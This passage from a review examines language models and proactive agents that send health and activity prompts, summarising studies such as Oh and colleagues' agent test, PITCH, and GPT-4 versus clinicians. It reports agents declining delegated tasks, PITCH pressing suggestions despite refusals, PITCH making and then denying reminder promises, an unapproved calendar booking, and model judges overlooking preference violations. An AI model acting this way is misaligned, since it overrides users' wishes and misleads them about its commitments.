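The rule works only as well as the program can estimate what the user wants. Oh and colleagues tested agents on an easier version of this problem, in which users had already stated their preferences. They built ten simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days each, with simulated users who wanted to approve everything, approve some things or delegate most of the work. For each task, the agent could quietly prepare material, make a suggestion or carry out the task.

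Claude Opus 5, the best of the nine models, chose the expected degree of initiative in 52.4% of tasks. The others averaged between 39% and 51%. The models ran without extended reasoning, but turning it on for GPT 5.6 Sol, one of the stronger ones, raised its score only from 51% to 54%. Stronger models have come out since. Most of the agents erred toward too little initiative. When the user had delegated a task, 77% of cases ended without a valid attempt to carry it out.

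Developers often have other language models grade an agent's behaviour because human raters are slow and expensive. In this study, two such judges rated how much the simulated user would trust the agent. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, even though it misjudged the user's wishes in almost half of its tasks. Their trust ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) but only weakly with whether the agent had respected the user's preference (0.23).

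Oh and colleagues conclude that the model judges overlook something people care about. The evidence is indirect, because the people and the judges rated different logs. Most of the agents' errors were also the timid kind, which people find easier to forgive. Even so, a team that tests a health program only with a model as judge could easily miss messages that users would resent.

### From errands to health messages

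An unapproved calendar entry is a bigger intrusion than a suggestion to take a walk, which Marta can ignore without having anything to undo. A message sent during hours she had blocked would be closer to the day 4 booking. An ordinary badly timed suggestion breaks no instruction, so it would presumably reduce trust by less than 1.86 points. But her program sends about two messages a day, and small losses of trust can add up.

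The study's design probably made the missteps stand out. Participants read a week of events in a few minutes, and in the language-class log the user repeats the instruction just before the agent ignores it. The questionnaire also reminded participants of their earlier trust rating before asking for a new one, which may have encouraged them to report a change. Someone living with the agent might have forgotten day 4 by day 7, or might be angrier because the calendar is their own. Participants also could not mute the agent, as an annoyed user of a health program can. Most were students, and all used language models at least four days a week, so their expectations of an agent may also be unusual.

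In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied twelve graduate students at Virginia Tech who spent two weeks with PITCH, a planning coach in the workplace chat program Slack that ran on GPT-4. It messaged them at times they had chosen, every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone. This is simpler than a JITAI, because the person's state did not affect whether PITCH contacted them.

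The students often cooperated, and five sent PITCH updates that it had not asked for. But 11 of the 12 refused a suggestion at least once, and the conversations show why. When one student mentioned a migraine, PITCH expressed sympathy and then proposed a focused work session three more times, until the student wrote "No thanks". About a third of the 336 conversations ended with a message that the student never answered. That figure overstates the students' impatience, because PITCH always sent the last message, even after a student wrote "Bye". Students could end a conversation only by ignoring it.

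PITCH also promised reminders that it could not send. One student asked it to bring up a database course the next day, and it agreed. When the student asked about the task that day, PITCH replied that nobody had mentioned one. Abbas and colleagues did not measure trust in this analysis, but research on robots suggests that such failures damage it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews that research and reports that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that had made amends in a simpler way, and that apologies become less effective as failures accumulate.

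Students used two versions of PITCH for one week each. One had a general aim of supporting productivity and well-being, while the other picked a specific goal at random each day, such as mindfulness or concentrated work. Students accepted suggestions more often in the random version (10.5% of their turns in the conversation, against 6.6%) and also refused them more often (3.7% against 1.2%). *PITCH* (2025) reports that, despite the higher acceptance rate in the random version, most students said in interviews and surveys that they preferred the general one and found the randomly chosen goals out of context and authoritarian.

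### Measuring trust over weeks

Field studies of health prompts tend to measure acceptance. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) found that acceptance held steady or rose in only one of its groups, and suggested intervention fatigue or boredom as possible reasons in the rest. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) also examined whether people accepted a prompt and could act on it, and found that evenings worked best.

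*Time2Stop* (2024) comes closer to measuring trust. In the study, 71 young adults, all heavy smartphone users, spent four weeks with a program that interrupted them when it detected that they were overusing an app. The program rotated daily between random timing, a fixed prediction model, and a model that learned from their feedback, with or without an explanation for the interruption. Participants trusted the learning versions more than the fixed model, and the fixed model more than random timing. Explanations increased trust a little further.

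Participants gave these ratings only once, at the end, after the researchers had told them which version had run on which days. The ratings therefore cannot show whether trust fell after a bad interruption and later recovered, and knowing that a version was "adaptive" may have led participants to rate it higher. The better-timed versions also interrupted people less often than random timing did, so some of the extra trust may reflect fewer interruptions rather than better-timed ones.

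Measuring trust repeatedly is feasible. *Missing Pieces* (2024) did it with gig drivers who used an AI scheduling tool on seven days over two weeks. It used only a few questions from longer trust questionnaires, because answering the full versions each time would have been a burden. Zargham and colleagues object that such questionnaires were developed for programs that only respond to requests, so they omit factors such as how comfortable a person is with the system taking the initiative. A short weekly survey for a health program would need at least one question about that.

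## GPT-4 compared with clinicians as the author of activity prompts

HeartSteps and most of the other programs described so far choose from messages that people wrote in advance. In June 2023, Haag and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace both the prewritten messages and the decision rule. They described a heart patient's situation to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and asked it whether to send a prompt and what the prompt should say. Lay people and health professionals did the same task. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers on every scale, although this is stronger evidence that it can write messages than that it can choose when to send them.

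### Why replace the decision rule

Haag and colleagues envisioned a program for people who have finished cardiac rehabilitation. Staff supervise exercise in person during rehabilitation, but once that support ends, many patients soon return to sitting for most of the day. They doubted that existing JITAIs could provide the missing support, since fixed rules scale badly and learning algorithms annoy people during the learning period.

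They proposed having a language model both decide when to send prompts and write them, partly because it can handle missing data. If Marta's calendar fails to sync, a rule that checks for meetings needs another rule for that case, whereas a language model can use the time of day and her recent steps instead.

Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, make a similar case from the perspective of psychotherapy. A conventional JITAI turns psychological states into numbers, combines them with a simple formula and produces a short list of recommendations, with error introduced at each stage. They imagine a patient who runs with a partner, Kiara, on Wednesdays and finishes work early on Fridays. A language model with this information could suggest asking Kiara to run on Friday, which no step-count threshold would produce.

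This argument is stronger for writing prompts than for timing them. A language model still depends on sensors and questionnaires, so their errors affect its prompts, and it can mention Kiara only if someone has told the program about her. It also lacks the evidence that the HeartSteps team got, by randomizing prompts, about when a walking suggestion works. A language model probably has decent common sense about when people dislike a buzzing phone, but designers also used common sense when they decided to prompt people who had been sitting, and the HeartSteps data gave that rule little support.

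### Three patients in fifteen situations

Haag and colleagues invented three patients, ranging from fairly low to high cardiac risk, and gave each a profile of personal details, health measurements and habits. For each patient they wrote five situations, which differed in how advisable a prompt would be. In one, a patient called Emily is knitting a scarf on a Thursday evening after watching television for a couple of hours. A cardiologist and a sports scientist checked that the patients and situations were realistic.

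Three groups then responded to all 15 situations. The first was ten lay people from the UK with no experience of giving exercise advice. The second was ten UK health professionals who gave such advice regularly: six clinical exercise physiologists, a nurse, a cardiologist, a physical therapist and a sports scientist. The third was GPT-4. Because its output varies from run to run, the researchers opened ten separate chats and gave each the same instructions as the human participants. Each group produced 150 responses, for a total of 450.

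For each response, the author first decided whether to send a prompt. If so, the author wrote a phone notification of up to 75 characters and a longer text of 100 to 300 characters for the app. If not, the author gave a reason. A notification such as "Dry until four. Fancy a ten-minute walk before your next meeting?" would use 65 of the 75 characters.

The raters were 27 other lay people and 11 other professionals, nearly all of whom worked in cardiac rehabilitation. Each scored 50 responses from 1 to 7, so every response got three lay ratings and at least one professional rating. For most of the session, raters did not know the source of each response. They also estimated how the patient would feel when they got the message. Haag and colleagues paid particular attention to annoyance and frustration, because these often accompany intervention fatigue.

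In the table, the first number in each pair is the average from lay raters and the second is the average from professional raters.

| Rating (1 to 7) | GPT-4 | Health professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 5.47 / 5.44 | 4.60 / 4.57 | 4.47 / 4.69 |
| Engaging | 5.94 / 6.07 | 4.58 / 4.75 | 4.35 / 4.83 |
| Effective | 5.85 / 6.07 | 4.58 / 4.83 | 4.36 / 4.96 |
| Professional | 5.86 / 5.97 | 4.74 / 4.85 | 4.54 / 5.02 |
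| Would annoy the patient | 2.09 / 2.09 | 2.77 / 2.76 | 2.56 / 2.71 |

Lay and professional raters agreed closely about GPT-4. They agreed less about the human authors, and the professional raters scored the lay authors above the professional ones on every row, though the differences are tiny. Haag and colleagues had included the professionals as a "gold standard", but clinical training seems to have made almost no difference on this task. They accept that writing prompts is not part of a clinician's normal work. Outperforming clinicians at it is therefore little evidence of clinical skill, and may be no harder than outperforming anyone else who rarely writes phone notifications.

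### Better wording, similar timing

GPT-4 outscored the professionals by 1.1 to 1.4 points on engagement, effectiveness and professionalism. Its lead was smaller, about 0.9 points, on appropriateness. That scale measured how appropriate it was to send the prompt in the given circumstances, so it relates most directly to the decision whether to send one.

Lay raters also left fewer negative comments on GPT-4's responses (31) than on the professionals' (80) or the lay people's (83). But when Haag and colleagues sorted the comments by theme, GPT-4 and the professionals had each received 24 complaints about the timing of their prompts, and the lay people had received 37. So GPT-4 did about as well as the professionals at choosing when to send prompts, and most of its advantage came from what it wrote.

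The difference shows in the case of Markus, the second invented patient, who has a day off, is in a good mood and has planned a walk. GPT-4 mentioned the walk in its prompt, and a lay rater wrote that the prompt "came at a good time" and that he would be ready to set off with his wife. One of the professionals also decided to send Markus a prompt at that moment, but left out the walk. A rater thought that this would feel impersonal and added, "I would think it was automated and not relevant".

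Tone also mattered. At another moment, one professional's message to Markus mentioned the risk of a further heart attack, and a rater feared that this would make his anxiety much worse. A rater who imagined receiving one of GPT-4's prompts very early in the morning expected to be "a bit frustrated and groggy" but still motivated. Six of the 24 complaints about the timing of GPT-4's prompts mentioned bad feelings, compared with 10 of 24 for the professionals and 18 of 37 for the lay people. Haag and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's friendlier wording softened the effect of poor timing.

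Friendly wording helps a single message but makes a program harder to evaluate. If raters overlook the bad timing of a well-written prompt, such as a cheerful one that wakes someone at dawn, a team that relies on their ratings will be slow to notice that its model keeps sending prompts at bad times.

The averages are also a weak test of timing because raters judged the decision and the message together. An engagement score is hard to interpret when the response was to send nothing. If raters marked silence down, authors who held back more often would have lost points, even where holding back was right. To judge a language model as a replacement for the decision rule, we would have to assess its decisions alone and count how often it sent a prompt at a bad moment and how often it missed a good one, which average ratings don't show.

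### Guessing the source

Near the end of the session, Haag and colleagues told the raters that the responses came from three kinds of author and asked them to guess the source of some responses. The lay raters got 54 of 162 guesses right, although they had expected to do much better. That is one in three, the rate expected from random guessing.

Haag and colleagues report that raters recognised GPT-4's responses more often than chance, identifying 43% correctly. But the raters attributed nearly half of all responses to GPT-4, including 46% of those written by professionals and 57% of those written by lay people. The 43% therefore reflects how often they guessed GPT-4 and does not show that they could recognise its writing.

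The raters then scored a few more responses with the source disclosed. Lay raters' average score for the appropriateness of GPT-4's responses was 4.85 when they did not know the source and 5.09 when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average rose from 4.75 to 5.45 for responses written by professionals and fell from 4.20 to 3.44 for those written by lay people. These two shifts were also not statistically significant, and the samples were small, but the professionals' average was higher than GPT-4's once the source was disclosed. Patients in a real program would normally know that software is writing to them, so the blind ratings may overstate GPT-4's lead. Haag and colleagues add that people who sign up for online studies may be unusually comfortable with AI, and that the professional raters tended to score GPT-4 lower when they knew the source.

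### From a good message to a good program

No patient received any of these messages. The raters sat at a desk and imagined how someone else would react, as part of a paid task that took the lay raters about 90 minutes. Haag and colleagues call the study formative and warn against confusing viability with proven effectiveness. Even an accurate forecast of a patient's mood would not show whether the patient then went for a walk, which the first HeartSteps trial measured.

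Each decision was also made with no record of earlier messages. Suppose Marta's program asks a language model five times a day whether this is a good moment, and the model reasonably says yes three or four times. She would then get between 126 and 168 messages in six weeks, compared with 84 under her fixed rule. A rater who saw any one of them might find it appropriate. The HeartSteps team had to build recent dosage into its algorithm to deal with this problem. A designer could add a log of earlier messages to the language model's prompt, but this experiment did not test whether the model would then hold back at the right times.

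The same gap affects the argument that generated text offers more variety. Haag and colleagues want generated text partly because templates become repetitive, but the raters judged individual responses, and nobody read a month of messages to the same patient. GPT-4 could word each day's message differently and still follow a pattern that Markus would recognise by the second week.

The human-written messages were also weaker than those a real program would use. Lay writers earned £10, plus £5 if their work was satisfactory, and professionals received a £30 voucher, each for writing up to 30 short texts. Teams that build template programs can draft, discard and edit messages, and test them on users before launch. The human responses in this study were closer to first drafts. Their ratings varied more than GPT-4's, so some must have scored well above the human average. A library that kept only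 the best of ten drafts for each situation would have compared better with GPT-4.

More importantly, the experiment did not compare the language model with a template program that uses a rule or a learning algorithm. That is the realistic alternative, since nobody is proposing to have clinicians write individual prompts for thousands of patients. Haag and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about that comparison. They think comparing a language model with rule-based programs would be almost impossible, because a language model can use information that a rule can't. But a trial could test both kinds of program with the same patients and phones and compare step counts.

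Haag and colleagues also propose a compromise for programs in which a wrong message could do more harm than a badly timed walking suggestion. Clinicians would define when the program must not send messages, and the language model would write the messages sent at other times. The proposal leaves open who would check the messages before they are sent, a question that also comes up in the case of the chatbot Tessa, discussed below. They published the peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

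### A practised coach

A second comparison went less well for the language model. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (Huang, Berry and colleagues, 2025), 87 adults in a year-long weight-loss trial rated ten coaching messages. A coach with a master's degree and years of experience leading weight-loss groups wrote five of them, and GPT-3.5, a weaker predecessor of GPT-4, generated the others. Each pair of messages responded to the same weekly record of weight, calories and exercise, taken from an earlier participant. The messages summed up a week, so neither the coach nor the model had to decide whether to make contact.

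In the first round, raters gave 89% of the coach's messages and 66% of the model's a score of at least 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the average gap was 0.55 standard deviations. Participants found GPT-3.5's messages negative, impersonal and too full of data. Huang and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to ask for, among other things, "a very encouraging and empathetic message with touches of humor". In the second round, the share of the model's messages rated at least somewhat helpful rose to 82%, compared with 88% for the coach, and participants mistook half of the model's messages for the coach's.

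In the detailed results for this round, the coach's messages still scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the model's, although the abstract says that the model's "matched" them. This small gap just reached significance (p = 0.037), but the test treated 200 pairs of ratings as independent even though each person supplied five, so it is weak evidence that any real gap remained. The two rounds also seem to have involved different people, 47 who were one month into the program and 40 who were at the end of it. But the coach's unchanged messages scored about the same in both rounds, so the second group was probably no more generous, and the new prompt probably accounts for most of the improvement.

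The model improved because the researchers read the participants' complaints and changed its instructions. The coach had no chance to revise, and the same feedback might have helped the coach too. Easy revision is still an advantage for someone building a program, since one new prompt changes every later message.

After reading only five of the model's messages, participants called them formulaic and inauthentic, with too many exclamation marks, and one compared them to "filling in boxes". GPT-3.5 is an old model and later ones write better, but these comments are a reason to doubt that generated text will keep users from getting bored. Readers seem to notice a formula quickly, even when the words are new.

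The results of the two studies differ for several possible reasons. GPT-4 was the better model, and Huang and colleagues' raters were participants in a weight-loss program who had some experience of coaching. The difference between the human writers probably matters most, because Huang and colleagues' coach did this kind of work for a living, while the professionals in the cardiac study were exercise experts with little practice at writing prompts.

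### Tests with later models

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations old, and some later comparisons have favoured language models more strongly. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, Mantena, Johnson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 3-70B on 3,268 exercise messages written by 25 human experts. Each message targeted one of five stages of readiness, from not considering exercise to already keeping it up. The researchers then showed 632 users of a heart-health app pairs of messages, one from the model and one from a human expert, and required them to choose between the two.

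For general messages, 85% of participants preferred the model's to the experts'. For messages matched to the participant's own stage, 68% did. The model's lead was smaller when the experts also tailored their messages, which suggests that part of a model's advantage over generic text comes from tailoring that people can do too. Two behavioural scientists, who did not know who or what had written each message, rated the model's messages at 4.4 out of 5 for likely effectiveness and the experts' at 2.8.

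This was a more demanding comparison in one respect, because specialists in motivation wrote the human messages. But only about 1% of the 62,616 app users whom Mantena and colleagues emailed gave complete answers. Half of those respondents were already in the last stage, keeping up regular exercise, and only 37 were in the first, so the people an activity program most needs to reach had little influence on the result. The forced choice between two messages also left out an option that every JITAI has, sending neither.

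It is unclear how much the extra training contributed, because Mantena and colleagues compared the trained model with the original only by reading examples. The original model's message told people to "take the first step towards a healthier you", while the trained model's message suggested ten-minute daily walks starting on Monday. The second message is more specific, but a better prompt might have produced it without extra training, as a better prompt improved GPT-3.5's coaching messages.

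Preference is also a poor check on whether the advice is right, because readers may like a message that suggests the wrong exercise for someone with heart failure. *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults* (2025) compared messages that three language models wrote about 13 chronic conditions with an international expert consensus on exercise in old age. A program for cardiac patients would need to test both preference and accuracy, and the raters in the GPT-4 study considered safety only as far as it affected their general impression.

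The review *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, published in July 2026, cites Haag and colleagues' result as evidence that language models can make activity programs more engaging. It also notes how much the studies differ, from a controlled trial with objective behavioural data to a rating study in which no user received a message. The four-week field trial discussed next sent messages from templates and from a language model to people's phones.

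## Four weeks of daily messages from templates, a bandit and a language model

The people who rated GPT-4's prompts above the clinicians' were judging messages written for someone else. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Ludwig Boltzmann Institute for Digital Health and Prevention in Salzburg instead asked 54 participants to rate messages sent to their own phones. Each participant received one message a day about physical activity for four weeks, sometimes from a template and sometimes written by a language model, and rated each one. The study also tested a combination in which a contextual bandit picks the behaviour change technique and a language model writes the message.

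*Investigating the Relationship Between Physical Activity and Tailored Behavior Change Messaging* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the statistics, and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds interviews with nine participants. Messages generated by the language model scored about one point higher than templates on a five-point scale. Letting the bandit choose the technique made no detectable difference to the ratings.

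### One day in the study

Most participants were students, with an average age of 21.7, who had answered a departmental email or a campus flyer. From day 2 to day 29, the app sent each participant a notification at a time of day they had picked. The notification led to a short survey about mood, stress, confidence in being active as planned, and willingness to be active with others. Participants also rated, from −3 to +3, whether they were currently more concerned with avoiding losses or pursuing gains. Finally, they wrote a few lines about the day.

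In an example input from Song and colleagues, confidence is 72 out of 100, willingness to join others is 64, the gain-or-loss score is +3, and the note reads, "I've been stressed but walking helps clear my mind." After receiving such input, the software picked one of five systems at random with equal probability.

| System | Who or what picks the technique | Who or what writes the message | Does the message draw on the note? |
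|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Psychologists, in advance | No |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists, in advance | No |
| Language model alone | Language model | Language model | Yes |
| Language model with history | Language model | Language model, with up to five earlier messages | Yes |
| Bandit plus language model | Bandit | Language model | Yes |

All five systems used the same four behaviour change techniques. In self-monitoring, people track their own activity, and the template was a request for the number of minutes walked since joining the study. Benefit framing stresses the gains from exercise, such as more energy, while loss framing stresses the harms of inactivity, such as poor sleep. Social comparison describes what other people are doing, and its template began, "Many others in your group are meeting their walking goals". The standard catalogue lists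 93 techniques, but the team used only four because a bandit needs more data with each option added.

The prompt for the language model, GPT-4 Turbo, included the survey answers, the note and descriptions of the techniques. One participant who was worn out after a party got a message saying that a gentle stroll might lift their spirits, and another got a message congratulating them on lifting weights and walking for an hour. Participants then rated the messages from 1 to 5. Song and colleagues call this rating acceptance, and Hofer and colleagues call the same rating helpfulness.

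The software picked a system at random each day, so each participant served as their own comparison. The program was simpler than a full just-in-time adaptive intervention because it did not decide whether or when to send a message. Participants saw a message only after opening the notification and filling in a survey, at a time that suited them. The study therefore tests what to say to people who are already paying attention, but not how they respond to the same messages when the program interrupts them.

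### How the bandit picks a technique

The bandit predicts the rating that each technique would get and favours the technique with the highest prediction. Its formula for technique a is

μ(a) = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + x₃β₃ + γ(a).

Here μ(a) is the expected rating, and the three x values are the day's answers about confidence, joining others, and gains or losses. The bandit learns the β values, which are the weights on those answers, and γ(a), a separate number for each technique. Like HeartSteps, it uses Thompson sampling, so it draws a random plausible value for each technique and picks the technique with the highest. The participant's rating then updates the estimates. All participants share one bandit, so a newcomer's first message reflects other people's ratings. The system that combines a bandit with the language model has its own bandit, trained on the ratings of that system's messages.

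Suppose the draw gives 0.4 for benefit framing, 0.1 for self-monitoring, −0.1 for social comparison and −0.3 for loss framing. On a day when a participant feels confident, the survey answers add 3.2 points, and the predictions, in the same order, are 3.6, 3.3, 3.1 and 2.9. On a bad day the answers add only 2.5, and the predictions are 2.9, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2. Benefit framing has the highest prediction on both days, 0.3 points above self-monitoring.

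The survey answers can never change how the bandit ranks the techniques, because the formula gives the answers the same weights for every technique. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that the best action "depends in no way" on a term that all the options share. The answers still help the bandit learn, since it can attribute a high rating to someone's confident mood instead of to the technique. But with this formula, it can find only the technique that works best on average. To learn that loss framing suits cautious people, for instance, it would need separate weights for each technique, 12 in total instead of three.

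That might not have helped much here. Song and colleagues later used the ratings to estimate how much each survey answer affected the appeal of each technique, and none of the nine estimates was statistically significant. Either the students' answers were of little use in predicting which technique would suit them, or 54 people were too few to detect a relationship.

In the combined system, the software puts the name of the chosen technique into the language model's prompt, along with the survey answers and the note. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not switch techniques." The model must return the name of the technique, an explanation of its reasoning and the finished message.

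### The ratings

Participants rated 941 messages, 62% of the 1,512 they would have rated if all 54 had responded every day. The last column of the table compares each system with the language model alone, after Song and colleagues adjusted for the technique, the survey answers, the day of the study and differences between people.

| System | Messages rated | Average rating | Adjusted difference |
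|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | 181 | 2.62 | −0.93 |
| Bandit with templates | 191 | 2.76 | −1.03 |
| Language model alone | 188 | 3.79 | (reference) |
| Language model with history | 198 | 3.89 | +0.08 |
| Bandit plus language model | 183 | 3.79 | +0.20 |

Ratings of templates and generated messages differ by about one standard deviation, which is far too large a gap to be chance. The differences among the three systems that used a language model could easily be chance. The bandit could still have a useful effect, since the 95% confidence interval for its adjusted difference runs from about −0.05 to +0.45.

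Even a perfect bandit could not have gained much from picking techniques. Compared with self-monitoring, the adjusted ratings were 0.23 points higher for benefit framing, 0.22 lower for social comparison and 0.30 lower for loss framing. Picking among the four at random would average 0.07 below self-monitoring, while always picking benefit framing would average 0.23 above it. The gain from always using the best technique would therefore be about 0.3 points, compared with about one point from having the language model write the message.

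The bandit also could not estimate the techniques' average ratings precisely. Each version had fewer than 200 ratings, or fewer than 50 per technique. Individual ratings varied by about 1.2 points around their average, so the standard error of the difference between two techniques was about 0.25 points at the end of the study, as large as benefit framing's lead over self-monitoring.

Greenewald and colleagues, two of whom work on HeartSteps, argued in 2017 that which message a person receives matters less to their experience than whether the program prompts them at all. The ratings are consistent with the choice of message mattering little. The study can't test whether prompting matters more, because every participant got a message every day.

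### A small decline and no clear change in motivation

Ratings fell slightly over the study. The estimated change was −0.00968 points per day, which over 28 days comes to

28 × (−0.00968) = −0.27 points.

The decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and about a quarter the size of the gap between templates and generated messages. It looks mild beside the fading effect of walking suggestions in HeartSteps, but ratings and step counts measure different things, and people can keep liking messages long after they stop acting on them.

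Hofer and colleagues suggest that varied wording delayed habituation, which is plausible because the team had only one template per technique. However, the published estimate pools all five systems, so it does not show whether ratings of generated messages fell more slowly than ratings of templates. Hofer and colleagues also describe the language model's advantage as consistent over time. If so, ratings of both kinds of message fell at about the same rate, which would count against their suggestion. The study also ended during final exams, when students may have had less patience with any advice to exercise.

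To look for a longer-term effect, Song and colleagues gave participants a 24-item questionnaire about their reasons for exercising on day 1 and again on day 30. They could match the two surveys for 28 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with "I feel guilty when I don't exercise" fell by 0.68, probably an improvement, while agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose by 0.46. With 24 items, one or two apparent changes would be expected by chance, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

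Exams may also have affected these answers. One student wrote that "exercising is too precious to even think about right now". Every participant received a mixture of messages from all five systems, so even a larger sample would not have shown which system caused any change. The questionnaire also can't show whether the program as a whole had any effect, because no group went without messages.

### The language model's preference for benefits

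When the language model picked the technique itself, it chose benefit framing 60% to 70% of the time. The systems with a bandit spread their choices more evenly over the four techniques.

The prompt probably caused some of this, because it linked positive gain-or-loss scores to benefit framing and negative scores to loss framing. If most students gave positive scores, the model could have chosen benefit framing most of the time just by following instructions.

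Language models also seem to favour options that sound good. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models repeatedly choose among three options with different payoffs. When the labels were random strings such as "f4tjo5", the models generally tried the options about as a standard bandit algorithm would. The researchers then labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". In one scenario, Qwen3-32B lost 79% of the maximum possible, against 15% for the standard algorithm, which does not read labels. Labels with positive or negative words had a weaker effect in the same direction. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite resisted misleading labels much better, though not always. The experiments were small, with ten runs per condition, but a model choosing between health messages might favour "boost your energy" over "increases your risk" for similar reasons.

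*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that models not instructed to explore often settle early on a poor option. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, 2025) describe a similar preference among models for a few conversational strategies and try to reduce it with further training.

An instruction may be a simpler remedy. Austin and colleagues got their models to try more options by warning them that labels could mislead and telling them to explore. But in the Toronto study, the prompt for the version with history already told the model to change course if the same technique kept recurring, and that version still chose benefit framing about as often as the version without history. Perhaps it had too little history to detect repetition, since participants rated fewer than four messages each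 from that system on average, and the history it received held at most five.

Narrowing may be reasonable. Benefit-framed messages had the highest average rating, 3.74, against 3.22 for self-monitoring, 3.13 for social comparison and 2.93 for loss framing. These averages exaggerate the difference, since the language model wrote most of the benefit-framed messages and its messages scored higher whatever the technique. Adjusting for this cuts the lead over self-monitoring from 0.52 points to 0.23. With either figure, benefit framing is the best choice for getting the highest rating the next day.

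Some participants nevertheless enjoyed the variety. One said that if people could choose their own approach, they would probably stick to a single type and never try the rest. Another liked comparison with others on some days but thought it "could either be beneficial or detrimental" depending on mood. A program that sends mostly benefit-framed messages would collect few ratings of other types, so it would be slow to detect such preferences.

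The bandits' variety may also be temporary. Participants rated 404 benefit-framed messages in total. If benefit framing made up 60% to 70% of the 386 messages from the two systems in which the language model chose the technique, a rough calculation from the published totals suggests that the other three systems together used it only about 24% to 31% of the time. Random selection would give 25%, so the bandits had barely begun to favour the best-rated technique. With several thousand more ratings, they would also use a narrower range of techniques, since Thompson sampling gradually settles on the option with the highest reward. A designer who wants lasting variety has to require it, for example by giving each technique a minimum probability, much as the HeartSteps team did for sending and not sending a prompt.

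### Dividing the work between a bandit and a language model

The combined system was rated no higher than the language model alone, so the ratings don't justify adding the bandit. Song and colleagues argue that a bandit is easier to interpret and monitor. A team can see the estimated value of each technique, how uncertain it is and when it changes. The language model also explains its choice, but it generates that explanation the same way it generates the message, with no guarantee that it describes how the choice was made.

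They also expect the combined system to be cheaper because its prompt doesn't have to present all four techniques. But their published prompt for it lists all four, so the saving is probably small, except compared with the version that includes earlier messages.

The averages were identical at 3.79, although the combined system sent fewer benefit-framed messages, the type people liked best. If the adjusted differences between techniques hold for generated messages, that mix lowered its average by about 0.16 points, and higher ratings for messages of the same type made up the difference. Song and colleagues note that its social comparison messages in particular received high ratings more often than those of the other systems. This small advantage may be chance, but if it is real, a technique that does poorly as a template can do well when a message connects it to someone's day.

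People rate individual texts, but the bandit records those ratings only by message type. One loss-framed message from the language model told a student that missing a walk could disrupt their sleep, but it also mentioned a benefit, that a quick walk is a great way to clear the mind. Messages of the same type can also differ in topic. If, for example, half the benefit-framed messages mention sleep and have an average rating of 4.2, while the other half mention heart health and average 3.2, the bandit records 3.7 for benefit framing and never learns that sleep was the better topic.

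*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) proposes a bandit that treats the generated text as the treatment. Song and colleagues report that this method lost less reward while learning in simulated activity programs. They also describe work by Karine and Marlin that reverses the roles, with a bandit proposing an option and a language model filtering it against the user's stated preferences. That might suit Marta if she had told the program she hates comparisons with colleagues.

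Hofer and colleagues point to another combination that nobody in the study received, in which a bandit picks the technique and the language model is given earlier messages and responses. This might produce more variety and fewer repeated suggestions, but it might also need more than four weeks to show any advantage, because both the bandit and the message history start without any data.

### Notes that called for an answer

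The interviews suggest why templates did so badly. Participants said that using the app was like keeping a diary that wrote back. Several came to expect replies in proportion to what they had put in, and felt that a long, personal note deserved a specific reply. One person who mentioned four things in a note said that the response "targeted every single one".

On other days the same person wrote a whole paragraph and received a request to record minutes walked. Another participant said, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." In the worst case, a participant wrote about the death of a close relative, got a generic reply and felt ignored.

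The study's design made such moments inevitable. It asked everyone for a note every day so that nobody could tell which system was in use, but two of the five systems could not use the note. Someone who responded on all 28 days would get a template after about 11 notes, whatever the notes contained. A team could avoid this by not asking for a note on days when a template will follow.

A template that follows a personal note reads as a snub, but the same template from a program that never asked for notes may read as an ordinary reminder. Part of the one-point gap in the main result therefore probably reflects people's reaction to being asked to write and then having what they wrote ignored. HeartSteps asked for no notes, so we can't infer from this study that its messages would have scored a full point lower than generated ones.

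Hofer and colleagues argue that when a system asks users for free text, acknowledging what the person wrote matters more than optimizing the technique. They also argue that a comparison with static templates can make a new system look better than it is. *MindfulAgents* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to personalise meditation sessions, similarly reports that participants felt more understood when a session mentioned their name, earlier sessions or current feelings.

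Participants also confided anxiety, stress and overwork, and one shared things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". The same person said that because the system was not an actual person, "I felt comfortable to say it to a computer system". Hofer and colleagues conclude that it may be better to present health programs plainly as tools than to have them imitate a friend.

This openness is useful because a language model can tailor a message only to the information it receives, but it also makes the program responsible for matters unrelated to step counts. The prompts instructed GPT-4 Turbo to keep to motivating physical activity and to avoid harmful or impolite language. They included no instructions for replying to someone who describes a loss or a crisis. Had the note about the relative's death gone to the language model, the prompts would still have steered the reply back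 to exercise. On such a day, Marta's program might do better to offer condolences and suspend its suggestions for a week.

In Oh and colleagues' study of proactive agents, a misstep reduced trust more than a good action restored it, which is a reason to take the bad days seriously. Hofer and colleagues did not track trust from day to day, so we don't know how long the effect of a bad message lasted. If a bad template message also lowered the next morning's rating, that would have counted against whichever system came up next, including the language model. In that case, the daily comparison understates the harm done by the template.

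### After the participants learned how it worked

Near the end of each interview, the participant ranked ten of their recent messages, two from each system, from most to least preferred. The interviewer then explained the five systems, and the participant ranked the messages again. A lower number in the table is a better rank.

| System | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|
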